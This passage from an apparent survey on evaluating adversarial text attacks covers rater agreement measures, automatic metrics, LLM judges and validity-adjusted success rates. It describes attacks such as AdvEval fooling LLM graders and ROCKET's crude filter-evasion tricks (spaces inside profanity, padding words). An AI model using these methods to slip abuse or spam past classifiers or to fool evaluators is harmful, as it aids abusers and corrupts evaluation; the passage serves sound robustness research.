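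The model can't make up for having only two raters, because two people give almost no information about how much raters vary. At least some texts also need more than one answer, because otherwise the model can't separate a text's quality from a rater's momentary whim.

A simpler safeguard is to treat the text as the unit of analysis. In *Stitching random text fragments into long-form narratives*, Pham, Russell and colleagues (2025) had language models assemble stories mostly from human-written fragments, then asked three annotators to judge 30 of them. The annotators called the stories coherent in 71% of their answers, with a 95% confidence interval of 53% to 85%, close to the interval for 30 independent answers. Treating all 90 answers as independent would have given a narrower interval, about 61% to 79%, but would not have accounted for how few stories there were.

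### Averages of ordered answers

Most studies average Likert scores, although the answers are only ordered, with no fixed distance between them. Averaging treats the step from "not clear" to "barely clear" as equal to the step from "almost clear" to "very clear", but raters may not see the two steps as equal.

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* reports averages for clarity but tests the difference with a Mann-Whitney test, which uses only the order of the answers. In effect, the test measures how often a randomly chosen score from one group is higher than one from the other. The averages and the test can favor different attacks. If every answer for attack A is 3, while 60% of the answers for attack B are 4 and the rest are 1, then A has the higher average (3.0 against 2.8), but a random score for B is higher than a random score for A 60% of the time.

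Originals and adversarial examples differ so much in clarity that the choice of method hardly matters. However, the published test result contains a mistake, because its $Z$ of −412.10 doesn't match its $p$-value of about $10^{-142}$, which corresponds to a $Z$ of about −25.

Averages are a convenient summary, especially for comparing attacks rated in the same task. If a paper also reports the distribution of scores, readers can check whether a small difference depends on the spacing assumed between points on the scale.

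### Measuring agreement

Suppose that two raters score the fluency of five sentences from 1 to 5.

| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Sentence 4 | Sentence 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Rater B | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Percentage agreement is the share of sentences with identical scores, here 3 out of 5, or 60%. Given how often these raters use each score, chance alone would produce 24% agreement, so kappa is $(0.60 - 0.24)/(1 - 0.24) \approx 0.47$. Fleiss' kappa makes a similar correction for chance with three or more raters.

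Both measures count a 4 and a 5 as complete disagreement. Krippendorff's alpha can give credit for near misses. It is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the average disagreement between scores for the same sentence and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between any two scores in the table. If we measure disagreement as the squared difference, $D_o$ is 0.4 and $D_e$ is 3.2, so alpha is about 0.88. The same ten scores thus give an agreement of 60%, 0.47 or 0.88, and a paper that reports "agreement" without naming the measure tells readers very little. Alpha also works when some raters skip some texts, which is useful on crowdsourcing platforms.

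Morris and colleagues measured agreement by counting how many of ten raters chose the most popular answer, and the average was 5.09. Random answering would have averaged about 3.8, because chance alone makes some answers more popular than others. On a scale where random answering is 0 and unanimity is 1, 5.09 is only about 0.21.

Even that may overstate agreement, because the measure would also rise if workers favored one answer regardless of the text. If 45% of workers always chose "agree", for example, the average would be at least 4.5. The same problem affects the comparison with the examples from the stricter version of TextFooler, which averaged 5.6. Raters may have agreed more about those texts, or they may have chosen "agree" more often overall. Krippendorff's alpha would help to separate these explanations.

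### When kappa is close to zero

Chance-corrected measures have the opposite weakness, because they can be very low when nearly everyone gives the same answer. Pham and colleagues' annotators said "yes" about 92% of the time when asked whether a story followed its writing prompt, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.040.

The published figures fit a pattern in which 8 of the 90 answers were "no", two of them for one story and one each for six others, and the annotators were unanimous on the remaining 23 of the 30 stories. On average, two annotators gave the same answer 84.4% of the time, but people who said "yes" at random 91% of the time would agree on 83.8%. Kappa measures only the agreement above that chance level, which here was just 0.6 percentage points.

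The annotators may still have been careful. Few stories failed to follow the prompt, so the annotators had little chance to show that they could recognise one that did. Label-match ratings can have the same problem. R&R's attack scored 0.99 on AG's News, so a single stray answer could largely determine kappa.

The same annotators also guessed whether a person or an AI wrote each story, with a kappa of −0.075. Their answers split 61% to 39%, and any two annotators agreed only 49% of the time, slightly less than chance. The two kappas are similar, although almost everybody gave the same answer to the earlier question and annotators disagreed on this one. Readers can see that difference only if a paper reports the raw agreement and the share of each answer alongside kappa.

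Raw agreement needs a clear definition too. Pham and colleagues also report a "majority agreement" of 0.922 for the first question and define it as how often two of the three annotators agree. With only two possible answers, at least two of three annotators always agree, so the value under that definition would be 1. The reported value instead matches the share of individual answers that agreed with the majority.

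### Same ranking, different scores

Raters can also agree on which attack is best while disagreeing on every score. Suppose that three raters score the fluency of three attacks:

| | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Rater 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Rater 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

No two raters give any attack the same score, and Krippendorff's alpha is only 0.33. But all three put the attacks in the same order. Kendall's $W$ measures this kind of agreement. If $m$ raters rank $k$ attacks, and $S$ is the sum of the squared differences between each attack's total rank and the average total, then

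$$W = \frac{12S}{m^2(k^3-k)}.$$

It runs from 0 to 1, and here it is 1.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM*, found a similar contrast in real ratings. Five annotators scored several systems' explanations of why 30 news claims were true or false.

| Quality rated | Krippendorff's alpha | Alpha after adjusting for use of the scale | Kendall's $W$ |
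|---|---|---|---|
| Misleadingness | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| Informativeness | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| Soundness | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Readability | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.64 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that the annotators used the scale differently but ranked the systems in much the same way. The middle column only partly supports this explanation. If strict and lenient scoring were the main problem, the adjustment should have raised alpha much more, but it made almost no difference for misleadingness. Averaging may be another reason. The paper doesn't give its formula for $W$, but if each annotator's ranking came from their average scores over all 30 claims, many disagreements about single explanations would have cancelled out.

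Whether low agreement on scores matters depends on how researchers use the ratings. To find out which attack produces the most fluent text, they mainly need raters to rank the attacks in the same order. But a fixed standard, such as the average of 4 that Morris and colleagues require for preserved meaning, depends on the scores themselves. If the three raters in the example each required a fluency score of 4, the first would pass two attacks, the second one, and the third none.

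## Can automatic metrics or language models replace the raters?

A program can score thousands of adversarial examples for less than it costs to pay people to rate a few hundred. That would solve the problem of small samples only if the program's scores matched the ratings people would give the same texts.

### Word overlap and sentence encoders

In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu and colleagues compared automatic metrics with the answers of their screened workers. They measured similarity in two ways. BLEU, a score borrowed from machine translation, measures how many words and short phrases two texts share. The other measure was sentence-encoder similarity. For fluency they used XLNet, a pre-trained language model, to calculate how probable each sentence $s$ is:

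$$\text{acceptability}(s) = \frac{\log P(s)}{\left(\frac{5+|s|}{5+1}\right)^{0.8}}.$$

The denominator grows with the sentence's length $|s|$, so long sentences don't score badly just for being long. The metric is the difference between the altered text's score and the original's.

The table shows the similarity scores on short Yelp reviews at the strong attack setting, with the cosine multiplied by 100.

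| Attack | BLEU | Sentence-encoder similarity |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 88.5 | 84.1 |
| HotFlip | 80.0 | 38.1 |
| TYC | 41.2 | −7.6 |

On these reviews, raters found only TextFooler's paraphrases acceptable. The encoder scores match that judgement, but HotFlip's BLEU score is close to TextFooler's. HotFlip changes only a few words, so most of the text still overlaps with the original, whatever the new words mean. Xu and colleagues conclude that encoder similarity and the acceptability score broadly follow human judgement, and that BLEU follows it less closely.

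This agreement covers only the averages of three attacks, which is a fairly easy test. The researchers also ran three worse attacks whose output raters never saw, and some of the metrics' clearest failures were on that output. At the weak setting, an attack called DeepFool produced incoherent sentences with a BLEU of only 20.1, but their encoder similarity was 61.7, close to HotFlip's 66.5. Against another classifier, DeepFool's texts scored slightly higher for acceptability than the originals. Xu and colleagues had first tried a BERT model trained to recognise acceptable sentences, but gave it up because it rated word salad as very acceptable.

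### Hate speech again

Every adversarial example in *R&R* had to reach an encoder similarity of 0.95, and the published averages are nearly all 0.97 or 0.98. The raters' average similarity scores ranged from 2.44 to 4.12, on a scale where 2 means "disagree" and 4 means "agree" that the meaning is the same. CLARE's film reviews had the lowest score, yet their average encoder similarity was 0.97 when the attacked classifier was BERT. A metric may be good at rejecting bad candidates and still be little help in judging the ones that pass.

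On hate speech, the paper reports that its own attack did worse with raters "despite good automatic metrics". The automatic figures below are for attacks on BERT.

| Attack | Encoder similarity | Raters' similarity (1 to 5) | Log perplexity | Raters' fluency (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.97 | 3.76 | 3.53 | 3.61 |
| CLARE | 0.97 | 3.89 | 3.99 | 4.41 |
| R&R | 0.98 | 3.59 | 4.06 | 3.94 |

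R&R has the highest similarity according to the encoder but the lowest according to raters. TextFooler has the lowest perplexity, which is supposed to indicate fluent text, but raters gave it the lowest fluency rating. The order of the perplexities changes for the other two classifiers. CLARE never has the lowest perplexity, although raters found its texts the most fluent by a wide margin.

The researchers suggest that the Twitter posts are too noisy for the metrics. They also found that TextFooler had succeeded on easier originals, whose log perplexity averaged 3.24, against 3.94 for R&R's. If those averages belong to the BERT figures in the table, TextFooler raised log perplexity by 0.29 and R&R by only 0.12. So perplexity, like a fluency rating, is hard to interpret without the originals' score.

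### Counting grammar errors

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* ran its adversarial examples through LanguageTool, a rule-based grammar checker. The checker found errors in 17.7% of them, while participants said the attack had added errors to 40.6%.

The checker looked for any error, while the participants looked for new ones. This difference can't explain the gap, because a text with an added error also contains an error, so by a common standard the checker's figure should be higher. The participants' figure for errors present is 38.9%, or about 44% if the answers were coded backwards, and both are more than twice the checker's.

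More likely, people use "grammar" more broadly than a rule-based checker does. Such a checker may well accept TextFooler's "predictable conspiring", because it has an adjective in front of a word that can pass for a noun. A reader who sees the phrase next to "predictable plot" may call it an error. If so, the checker detects real errors but misses much of what readers object to.

Papers still use LanguageTool in this role. Guo and colleagues report that TextFooler increased grammar errors on film reviews by about 1%, whereas participants in the earlier survey thought it had added errors to 50.5% of its texts. The figures can't be compared directly, because the first is a change in the number of errors and the second is a share of texts. But a reader who saw only the first would think much better of TextFooler's grammar than one who saw only the second.

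### When the attack optimises the metric

All these comparisons treat the metric as an outside check, but many attacks use the same metric to choose their texts. R&R's search penalises a candidate for higher perplexity than the original and for encoder similarity below 0.95, and the paper then reports perplexity and encoder similarity. LBA, the attack by Guo and colleagues, maximises a weighted sum of four scores:

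$$Q = 0.25\,S + 0.50\,C + 0.15\,G + 0.10\,P.$$

Here $S$ is encoder similarity, $C$ rewards changing fewer words, $G$ comes from LanguageTool and $P$ from perplexity. The paper's main tables compare LBA with competing methods on the same four properties, using the same encoder, grammar checker and language model.

Selecting texts by a metric raises their scores on that metric more than it improves the texts. Suppose that an attack finds 50 candidates that fool the classifier and keeps the one with the highest score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the winner will be about 2.25 standard deviations above the average candidate. If the metric has a correlation of $r$ with raters' judgements, raters will on average place the winner $2.25r$ standard deviations above the average. With $r = 0.5$, that is about 1.1, so the improvement looks twice as large on the metric as it does to raters. This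 assumes that the correlation holds for extreme scores, but a hard search is especially likely to find texts that the metric scores highly and raters don't.

On one-sentence film reviews, LBA's lead over a rival called TextHoaxer shrank under a different measure. With the smallest number of queries allowed, LBA did better on encoder similarity (0.85 against 0.79), words changed (14% against 22%) and perplexity (209 against 304). The researchers then had GPT-4o, which had played no part in the search, label the altered reviews. It gave the original label to 66.2% of LBA's texts and 66.1% of TextHoaxer's. On news items, LBA led by 5 points. Label preservation isn't the same as similarity, so the film-review result doesn't prove that LBA's other gains were meaningless, but it does show that the optimised scores can be a poor guide to whether a text keeps its label.

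Reporting a different metric from the one used in the search helps only partly, because two encoders trained on similar text may make many of the same mistakes.

### Language models as judges

A language model can fill in the same rating form as a human. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, tried this on short stories and adversarial examples. They gave several models the same instructions and questions that three English teachers had received, and concluded that the models gave higher ratings to the texts the teachers rated higher.

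On the stories, that holds much better for groups of texts than for single ones. The teachers and text-davinci-003, the strongest model the researchers could query automatically, both rated human-written stories above stories by GPT-2, an older language model. For individual stories, the researchers measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two judges put all the texts in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. On grammar, $\tau$ was only 0.12 to 0.14. Ignoring ties, this means the model's and the teachers' ratings agree on which of two randomly chosen stories is more grammatical roughly 57% of the time. For relevance to the writing prompt, they agree about 70% of the time. Some of this disagreement must come from the teachers, who didn't agree well with one another.

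The models also used the scale differently from the teachers. The teachers rated the human-written stories 3.78 on average for enjoyment, while text-davinci-003 averaged 3.99 and ChatGPT 2.44. Researchers therefore can't simply apply a threshold meant for human ratings, such as the 4 that Morris and colleagues set for preserved meaning, to a model's ratings.

These models are long out of date. Later studies have compared newer ones with people on adversarial text directly.

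*Unveiling the Achilles' Heel of NLG Evaluators* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents AdvEval, an attack on programs that grade machine-written dialogue, summaries and questions. One language model (GPT-4 or PaLM 2) writes candidate texts and judges them in place of a human, and the attack looks for texts on which the model and the attacked program disagree. The table shows how often the model agreed with the majority of three annotators, who marked 780 texts as good or not good.

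| Attack that produced the texts | Dialogue | Summaries | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 78.3% | 99.0% |
| BERTAttack | 78.0% | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| AdvEval | 75.0% | 78.3% | 72.0% |

On average, the model agreed with the majority of three annotators about 82% of the time, while the highest agreement between annotators was 77%. A majority of three is less erratic than one person and so easier to agree with, which means the higher figure doesn't show that the model beat the humans. If 77% is the share of matching answers between two annotators, and they make independent mistakes equally often, each is right about 87% of the time. A fourth annotator of the same ability would then match the majority about 83% of the time, roughly as often as the model did.

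But the judge's agreement was 75% on AdvEval's own texts and about 86% on the others. AdvEval selected its texts partly by this judge's scores, and that circularity could explain the drop. AdvEval's texts may also have been harder to judge, because they are subtler than TextFooler's, which often fail obviously.

*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared a model judge with two annotators. The annotators applied the judge's own rubric to 150 examples and decided, among other things, whether the altered text meant the same as the original. The judge's kappa with the annotators was 0.68 and 0.64, and the kappa between the annotators was 0.63. With 150 examples, differences this small could easily be chance, so the model agreed with each annotator about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. This is probably the best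 direct evidence here for using a model to judge similarity.

The judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, was also one of the attacked models. The researchers checked whether it judged its own answers more leniently and found that its agreement with people was similar on its own answers and on another model's. However, that check covered only whether an answer contained made-up claims. It did not test whether a model misled by an altered text can still judge if the text kept its meaning.

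### Can a model check the label?

Xu and colleagues argued in 2020 that label preservation needs a human decision. Guo and colleagues used both GPT-4o and ten volunteers, and their results look very similar. The table shows the share of correct labels.

| Attack | One-sentence reviews: GPT-4o | One-sentence reviews: volunteers | IMDB: GPT-4o | IMDB: volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLA | 60.6% | 62.8% | 61.0% | 64.4% |
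| TextHoaxer | 66.1% | 66.0% | 88.8% | 88.6% |
| LeapAttack | 65.5% | 67.5% | 88.9% | 86.9% |
| HQA-Attack | 62.4% | 65.2% | 89.3% | 88.3% |
| LBA | 66.2% | 70.4% | 91.9% | 90.6% |

The figures in each pair differ by at most 4.2 points, and both kinds of judge ranked LBA first and HLA last on both datasets. But they didn't label the same texts. The volunteers' texts came from attacks that could query the classifier nearly twice as often, which usually leads to smaller edits. Similar averages can also hide disagreement about individual texts. If a model and a person each mislabel a third of the texts, they could disagree on as many as two-thirds of them.

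Another reason for caution with public datasets is that GPT-4o may have been trained on the original IMDB reviews. It could then match an altered review to its original and give the original label, even when the new wording no longer supports it. Using reviews that were not in its training data would avoid this problem.

Guo and colleagues also asked GPT-4o whether it fully understood each text. It answered that it did for only 15.5% of LBA's news items, although it labelled 87.4% of them correctly. The paper doesn't report this figure for the original texts, so we can't tell whether LBA garbled the texts or GPT-4o rarely gives that answer even for clear ones.

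The wording of a prompt matters as much as the wording of a form for human raters. *SentAttack* (2026) prompts a GPT model to score fluency from 1 to 5 and to disregard whether the text "is an adversarial attack". A form for people would leave that out, because it would alert them that the text might be adversarial. In *TextCloak* (2026), which alters texts so that others can't usefully train models on them, three people and three language models score the same texts on the same three-point rubric, which makes their scores easier to compare.

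### Cheap, consistent and possibly fooled

Language models have some advantages over crowdworkers. They process all of a long review, while crowdworkers may skim the second half to save time, and they can score every adversarial example instead of a sample of 100. They may also have information that raters lack, such as whether a reported event took place, which could help with fake news.

Consistency is a more doubtful advantage. Single scores from Chen and colleagues' model judge were sometimes unstable, so they had it score each text eight times and took the average. Averaging reduces that noise but not any bias the scores share, so the eight scores are more like repeated ratings from one person than ratings from eight people.

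Swapping one model judge for another could also change the result. In *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026), a study of ordinary generated text, the judge Qwen3.5 matched human verdicts on grammar and meaning 80.9% of the time, but matched another judge, GPT-5.4, only 73.4% of the time.

The more serious worry is that texts that fool the classifier may also fool the judge. Chen and colleagues attacked several language models used as graders. In 88 of 100 cases from one set of dialogues, AdvEval found a bad reply that Vicuna-13B overrated. TextFooler, an attack designed for classifiers, did the same to Baichuan-13B in 98 of 100. PaLM 2 determined which replies were bad, so these counts also depend on a model judge, but they are too high to dismiss.

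A model judge can also fail without a clever attack. In *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (2025), models graded questions and answers about set documents. The organisers then replaced or scrambled the questions but kept the answers, which should have sharply lowered the scores. GPT-4.1-nano's average fell from 65.5 to 26.4, but Mistral-7b's fell only from 62.5 to 57.7. Pairs of unrelated texts would provide a similar test for both models and human raters who judge similarity.

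A model judge is even less independent when a language model also writes the adversarial examples, because the judge may favour prose like its own. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) had both people and models rewrite personal statements, then recruited 349 other people to judge how realistically each version followed from a three-sentence summary of the original statement. The people's rewrites scored worse than the originals, so the researchers discarded the 70 lowest-rated of 293. The models' rewrites did not score worse, and the researchers kept them all. Had a model given those ratings, readers could reasonably have wondered whether it favoured the models' rewrites.

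### Having people check a sample

Researchers don't have to choose between people and models. They can have a model judge everything and people judge a random part of it.

Researchers can use the human sample to decide whether the model is good enough. Calderon and colleagues propose a test for this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). The test leaves out one human annotator at a time and scores the model by how often it matches the remaining annotators at least as well as that person does. It scores the person against the model in the same way, then subtracts a small allowance, $\varepsilon$, from the person's score because the model is cheaper. The model passes if its score is significantly higher than this reduced score for at least half of the annotators.

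*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), a study of how language models work internally, used this test with $\varepsilon$ set at 0.15. Three graduate students judged 50 items under the same instructions as the model. On one task, the model matched the other two students at least as well as the left-out student did 89% of the time, and the left-out student matched them at least as well as the model did 81% of the time. Ties count for both, so the figures add up to more than 100%. The model won against two of the three students and passed. Because $\varepsilon$ gives the model an allowance, a model that passes may still be somewhat worse than a person.

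The human sample can also correct the model's average. Let $\bar m_{\text{all}}$ be the model's average over all the texts, and let $\bar m_{\text{sample}}$ and $\bar h_{\text{sample}}$ be the model's and the people's averages over the sample. The corrected estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \bar m_{\text{all}} + (\bar h_{\text{sample}} - \bar m_{\text{sample}}).$$

Suppose a model classifies 80% of 2,000 adversarial examples as keeping their original label. Human raters check a random 200 of the 2,000 and find that the label survived in 71%, while the model's figure for the same 200 is 79%. Subtracting this 8-point overestimate from 80% gives a corrected estimate of 72% for the full set.

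The gain depends on how often the human and automatic labels disagree on individual texts. If they differ on 14% of the sample, the margin of error is about 5 points, compared with 6 for the human labels alone, an improvement that would otherwise take roughly 90 extra human-labelled texts. If they differ on only 8%, the smallest share possible with an 8-point gap, the margin falls to about 4 points, which would otherwise take more than 450 human-labelled texts.

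The sample that people check has to be random, because checking only the texts the model labeled with low confidence would miss the errors it makes with high confidence. Each attack also needs its own sample. If the model's scores are 8 points too high for one attack and accurate for another, applying the same correction to both will leave two equally good attacks 8 points apart.

It also helps to read the texts on which people and the model disagree, because a kappa alone doesn't show why they disagree. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a model judge agreed reasonably well with people on fluency but less well on whether a text followed its instruction. Much of the gap came from 176 examples with a common pattern. For instance, when asked to "explain a belief", the tested model explained what a belief is, which the judge accepted and the people didn't.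 A clearer rubric might have settled these cases.

Calibration makes the model agree with the raters on average, so the model also reproduces their mistakes. On film reviews, researchers can measure those mistakes by including the original reviews in the sample. On fake news, where the model may be more accurate than the raters, calibrating it to their guesses could make it less accurate. The human ratings would have to come from fact-checkers with access to the evidence.

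## How do human ratings change an attack's reported success?

An attack's success rate includes texts whose correct label has changed. To leave them out, researchers can multiply the success rate $s$ by the share $v$ of successful examples that raters find valid:

$$\text{adjusted success} = s \times v.$$

Suppose that two attacks each try to alter the same 100 correctly classified reviews.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
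|---|---|---|
| Reviews on which it fools the classifier | 90 | 60 |
| Share of those that raters find valid | 40% | 80% |
| Valid examples | 36 | 48 |

A leads by 30 points before the adjustment, but B leads by 12 after it. If each valid share came from 100 rated examples, the margin of error on B's lead would be about 10 points.

Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o label altered texts partly to check whether their attack succeeded by changing the meaning. GPT-4o correctly labelled 91.5% of the unaltered one-sentence film reviews but only 66.2% of LBA's versions. If GPT-4o is equally accurate on both, the earlier correction for raters' mistakes gives a valid share of about 70%, so roughly 30% of LBA's successes on these reviews would no longer count.

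The multiplication slightly understates what attacks can achieve, because most attacks stop at the first text that fools the classifier. If that text is invalid, it counts as a failure in the adjusted rate, though a longer search might have found a valid one. The alternative is to build the raters' standards into the search.

### Turning ratings into limits

Morris and colleagues used human ratings to set stricter limits on TextFooler, which swaps one word for another only if the cosine between their vectors is at least 0.5. They had raters judge pairs of words, compared the answers with the cosines, and raised the minimum to 0.9. Using that limit, they generated altered passages at five minimum levels of sentence-encoder similarity, from 0.95 to 0.99. They collected ten answers on each of 100 examples per level, for a total of 5,000. At 0.98, raters agreed on average that the changes preserved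 the meaning, so they made that the second limit. They used a grammar checker, LanguageTool, for the third.

The table compares TextFooler with the stricter version, which Morris and colleagues call TFAdjusted. Both attacked BERT.

| | IMDB | Yelp | One-sentence film reviews | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning preserved (1 to 5), TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 | not rated | not rated |
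| Meaning preserved (1 to 5), TFAdjusted | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 | not rated | not rated |
| Success rate, TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Success rate, TFAdjusted | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Drop in success (points) | 71.1 | 87.9 | 76.0 | 87.3 | 80.3 |

Ratings for meaning preservation rose to about 4, the threshold Morris and colleagues had proposed, although the Yelp rating was slightly lower. The attack's success rate fell by at least 71 percentage points on every dataset. Morris and colleagues conclude that classifiers are relatively robust to current synonym attacks when the attacks have to preserve meaning and grammar.

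The word limit accounts for most of the drop. When Morris and colleagues removed it but kept the sentence limit and grammar check, success rose to between 53% and 87%, depending on the dataset. Removing only the sentence limit raised it to between 23% and 45%, and removing only the grammar check added less than 2 points. The attack's success therefore depends mainly on the word-pair ratings, which raters gave without seeing the words in a sentence.

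A limit based on such ratings will reject some good swaps. In the ten attempts that Morris and colleagues print, TextFooler fooled BERT nine times and TFAdjusted once. The stricter limits rightly blocked the change from "powerful" to "pompous", but they also blocked a change from "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which hardly affects the meaning and which many readers would probably accept. The 76-point drop on one-sentence film reviews therefore doesn't mean that 76% of the attacks produced invalid texts.

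Three estimates for those reviews show how much depends on the standard:

- Jin and colleagues' volunteers found that 92% of TextFooler's altered reviews kept their label. Multiplying 86.6% by 92% gives about 80%, though the volunteers rated texts that had fooled a different classifier.
- The average meaning score of 3.37 allows at most 79% of the examples to reach the pass mark of 4, which leaves at most 68%.
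- The stricter search succeeds on 10.6%.

The limits also depend on the programs that enforce them. The 0.98 limit applies to one sentence encoder, and another encoder could give the same score to much worse texts. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples (2020)* adds that an attack may appear to succeed by exploiting a mistake in the limits rather than one by the classifier, for example when the encoder wrongly scores two texts as equivalent. The paper proposes attacking the limits directly to find such mistakes.

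### A better search or looser limits?

One attack can also look better than another because its limits on word swaps are looser. Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than Alzantot and colleagues did for their genetic attack. But TextFooler had more words to choose from, because it required a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 between a word and its replacement, while the genetic attack required at least 0.75.

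Morris and colleagues ran both search methods under the same limits on 1,000 one-sentence film reviews. With TextFooler's limits, the genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of reviews and TextFooler's own search on 91.1%. With the strict limits, the figures were 12.0% and 10.6%. TextFooler's apparent advantage had come from its looser limits. The 1.4-point gap under the strict limits could be chance, but the 3.9-point gap under TextFooler's limits probably isn't. The genetic search needed over 40 times as many queries as TextFooler's search.

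(The 91.1% differs from the 86.6% in the table above, which matches Jin and colleagues' published result. The higher figure presumably comes from a new run.)

Looser limits also matter for training, because researchers sometimes add adversarial examples to a classifier's training data under their original labels. From 9,595 training reviews, TextFooler produced 7,382 examples and TFAdjusted produced 825. Adding TextFooler's examples slightly lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary reviews, while TFAdjusted's slightly raised it. Wrong labels could explain this difference, although the two sets also differed greatly in size. Neither set made BERT significantly harder to attack.

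### Putting each example to a vote

Tuned limits can raise the average quality of an attack's output, but they can't show whether a particular text is valid. For *Adversarial GLUE (2021)*, a test set for language models, Wang, Xu and colleagues had people vote on individual examples. The texts came from five tasks in GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. These tasks include MultiNLI and sentiment in film reviews.

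For each task, 100 Mechanical Turk workers practised on 20 unaltered examples and saw the correct answer after each one. Workers needed to get at least 85% right to continue, and 70 qualified for film reviews but only 33 for MultiNLI. They earned $0.40 to $1.00 per batch for practice, and the rate doubled for the main task, where a batch had ten examples. If the doubling applied to the whole batch, they earned 8 to 20 cents per answer.

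Five workers then labelled each altered text, which stayed in the test set only if at least four of them chose the original label. Wang and colleagues report that only around 10% of the generated examples passed. In the abstract, they write that the other 90% or so either changed the original meaning or misled the annotators.

That overstates what the raters found, because automatic filters removed most of the examples before the raters saw them. One filter removed examples that failed to fool two other classifiers, although fooling other classifiers has nothing to do with validity. Another removed texts with more than 15% of their words changed. For the five attacks that alter individual words, these filters removed 77% to 85% of the successes, depending on the task. From the published removal rates, we can calculate that the raters passed 47% of the film reviews they saw and 29% of the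 MultiNLI pairs.

Some unaltered texts would fail the vote too. The qualified workers labeled 80.4% of 100 new MultiNLI pairs correctly on average, below the score they had needed to qualify. If their mistakes were independent, an unaltered pair would get at least four correct votes out of five only about 75% of the time, so the baseline for the 29% is roughly 75%, not 100%.

Wang and colleagues also calculated a "curated" success rate, the share of correctly classified originals for which the attack produced an example that fooled the classifier and passed every filter. The "passed by raters" figures below again come from the removal rates. TextBugger mostly adds typing errors, such as "hu ge" for "huge".

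| Attack and dataset | Success rate | Curated success rate | Passed by raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, film reviews | 95.4% | 9.0% | 37% |
| PSO, film reviews | 89.1% | 8.3% | 35% |
| TextBugger, film reviews | 88.1% | 8.9% | 78% |
| PSO, MultiNLI | 78.5% | 3.5% | 23% |
| TextBugger, MultiNLI | 69.4% | 8.9% | 65% |
| TextFooler, MultiNLI | 61.5% | 1.6% | 22% |

On MultiNLI the ranking reverses, as in the invented example. PSO fools the classifiers more often than TextBugger, but TextBugger has more than twice the curated success rate. On film reviews, TextFooler and TextBugger have almost the same curated success rate. Raters passed 78% of the TextBugger examples they saw and only 37% of TextFooler's, but the automatic filters had already removed more of TextBugger's. A curated rate based only on the classifier's errors and the raters' votes would measure valid success better.

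Raters did not vote on about a third of the finished test set, because Wang and colleagues assumed that hand-written examples were valid, as were examples that only add a distraction, such as "and true is true" at the end of a sentence.

### Which ratings should count?

TextBugger did well partly because the raters voted only on the label, and its typing errors can look very bad without making a review any less positive. Whether such errors should count against an attack is disputed.

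*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* argues that adversarial text meant for human readers must be both valid and natural. If readers don't find a hateful post hateful, or suspect that a program altered a phishing email, the attack has failed even though it passed the filter. In one of the paper's examples, an altered fake-news story mentions a "Donald Hobo", a name unlikely to fool readers. The researchers conclude that attacks on systems with human readers succeed less often in practice than attack papers report. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* similarly considers misspellings and bad grammar acceptable only when the aim is to make a classifier more robust.

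In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022; not the Chen of the AdvEval paper) argue that people who post abuse want to get past the filter and offend someone, and have no reason to hide their edits. In the paper's example, the PWWS attack replaces words in a profane sentence until it is close to nonsense. A real attacker just puts a space inside the swear word and adds "peace peace peace" at the end, which obviously alters the sentence but keeps the profanity.

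Chen and colleagues give first priority to fooling the detector, keeping the malicious meaning and using few queries. Small edits and good grammar come second. They accept that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally, so they would sacrifice fluency only when it conflicts with the first three goals. Their argument covers only security research. For examples meant as training data, they want small, high-quality edits.

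To test the idea, they released Advbench, a collection of datasets on problems such as spam and hate speech, and built an attack called ROCKET from six crude tricks, including inserting a space, swapping two letters and adding harmless words. On hate speech, ROCKET fooled the classifier on 72.4% of posts, compared with 10.4% for TextFooler, and used about a quarter as many queries. On one set of spam emails, both attacks almost always failed. *From Hero to Zéroe (2020)* had already called synonym and paraphrase attacks implausible for spam and social media, and tested simple spelling changes instead.

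Both sides want the altered text to keep its harmful meaning, but they disagree about how often attackers also need it to look natural. In the blog post *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks*, Salijona Dyrmishi, first author of the 378-person study, argues that real attackers aim for highly realistic text. Her example is a scam that begins "You have win the lottery", which might pass a filter but would make most readers hesitate. Chen and colleagues cite samples of real users' tricks and security research on illicit online promotion, where attackers used simple methods. That is good evidence that crude attacks are common, but it doesn't show how well they persuade. Chen and colleagues have the stronger case for abuse, where persuasion is irrelevant, but naturalness matters much more in a scam because the reader has to trust it.

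Dyrmishi and her co-authors also say that the right criteria depend on the use. The table applies this to four cases. In the last, a writer hides personal traits from a classifier, a kind of privacy application that Tonni and colleagues mention.

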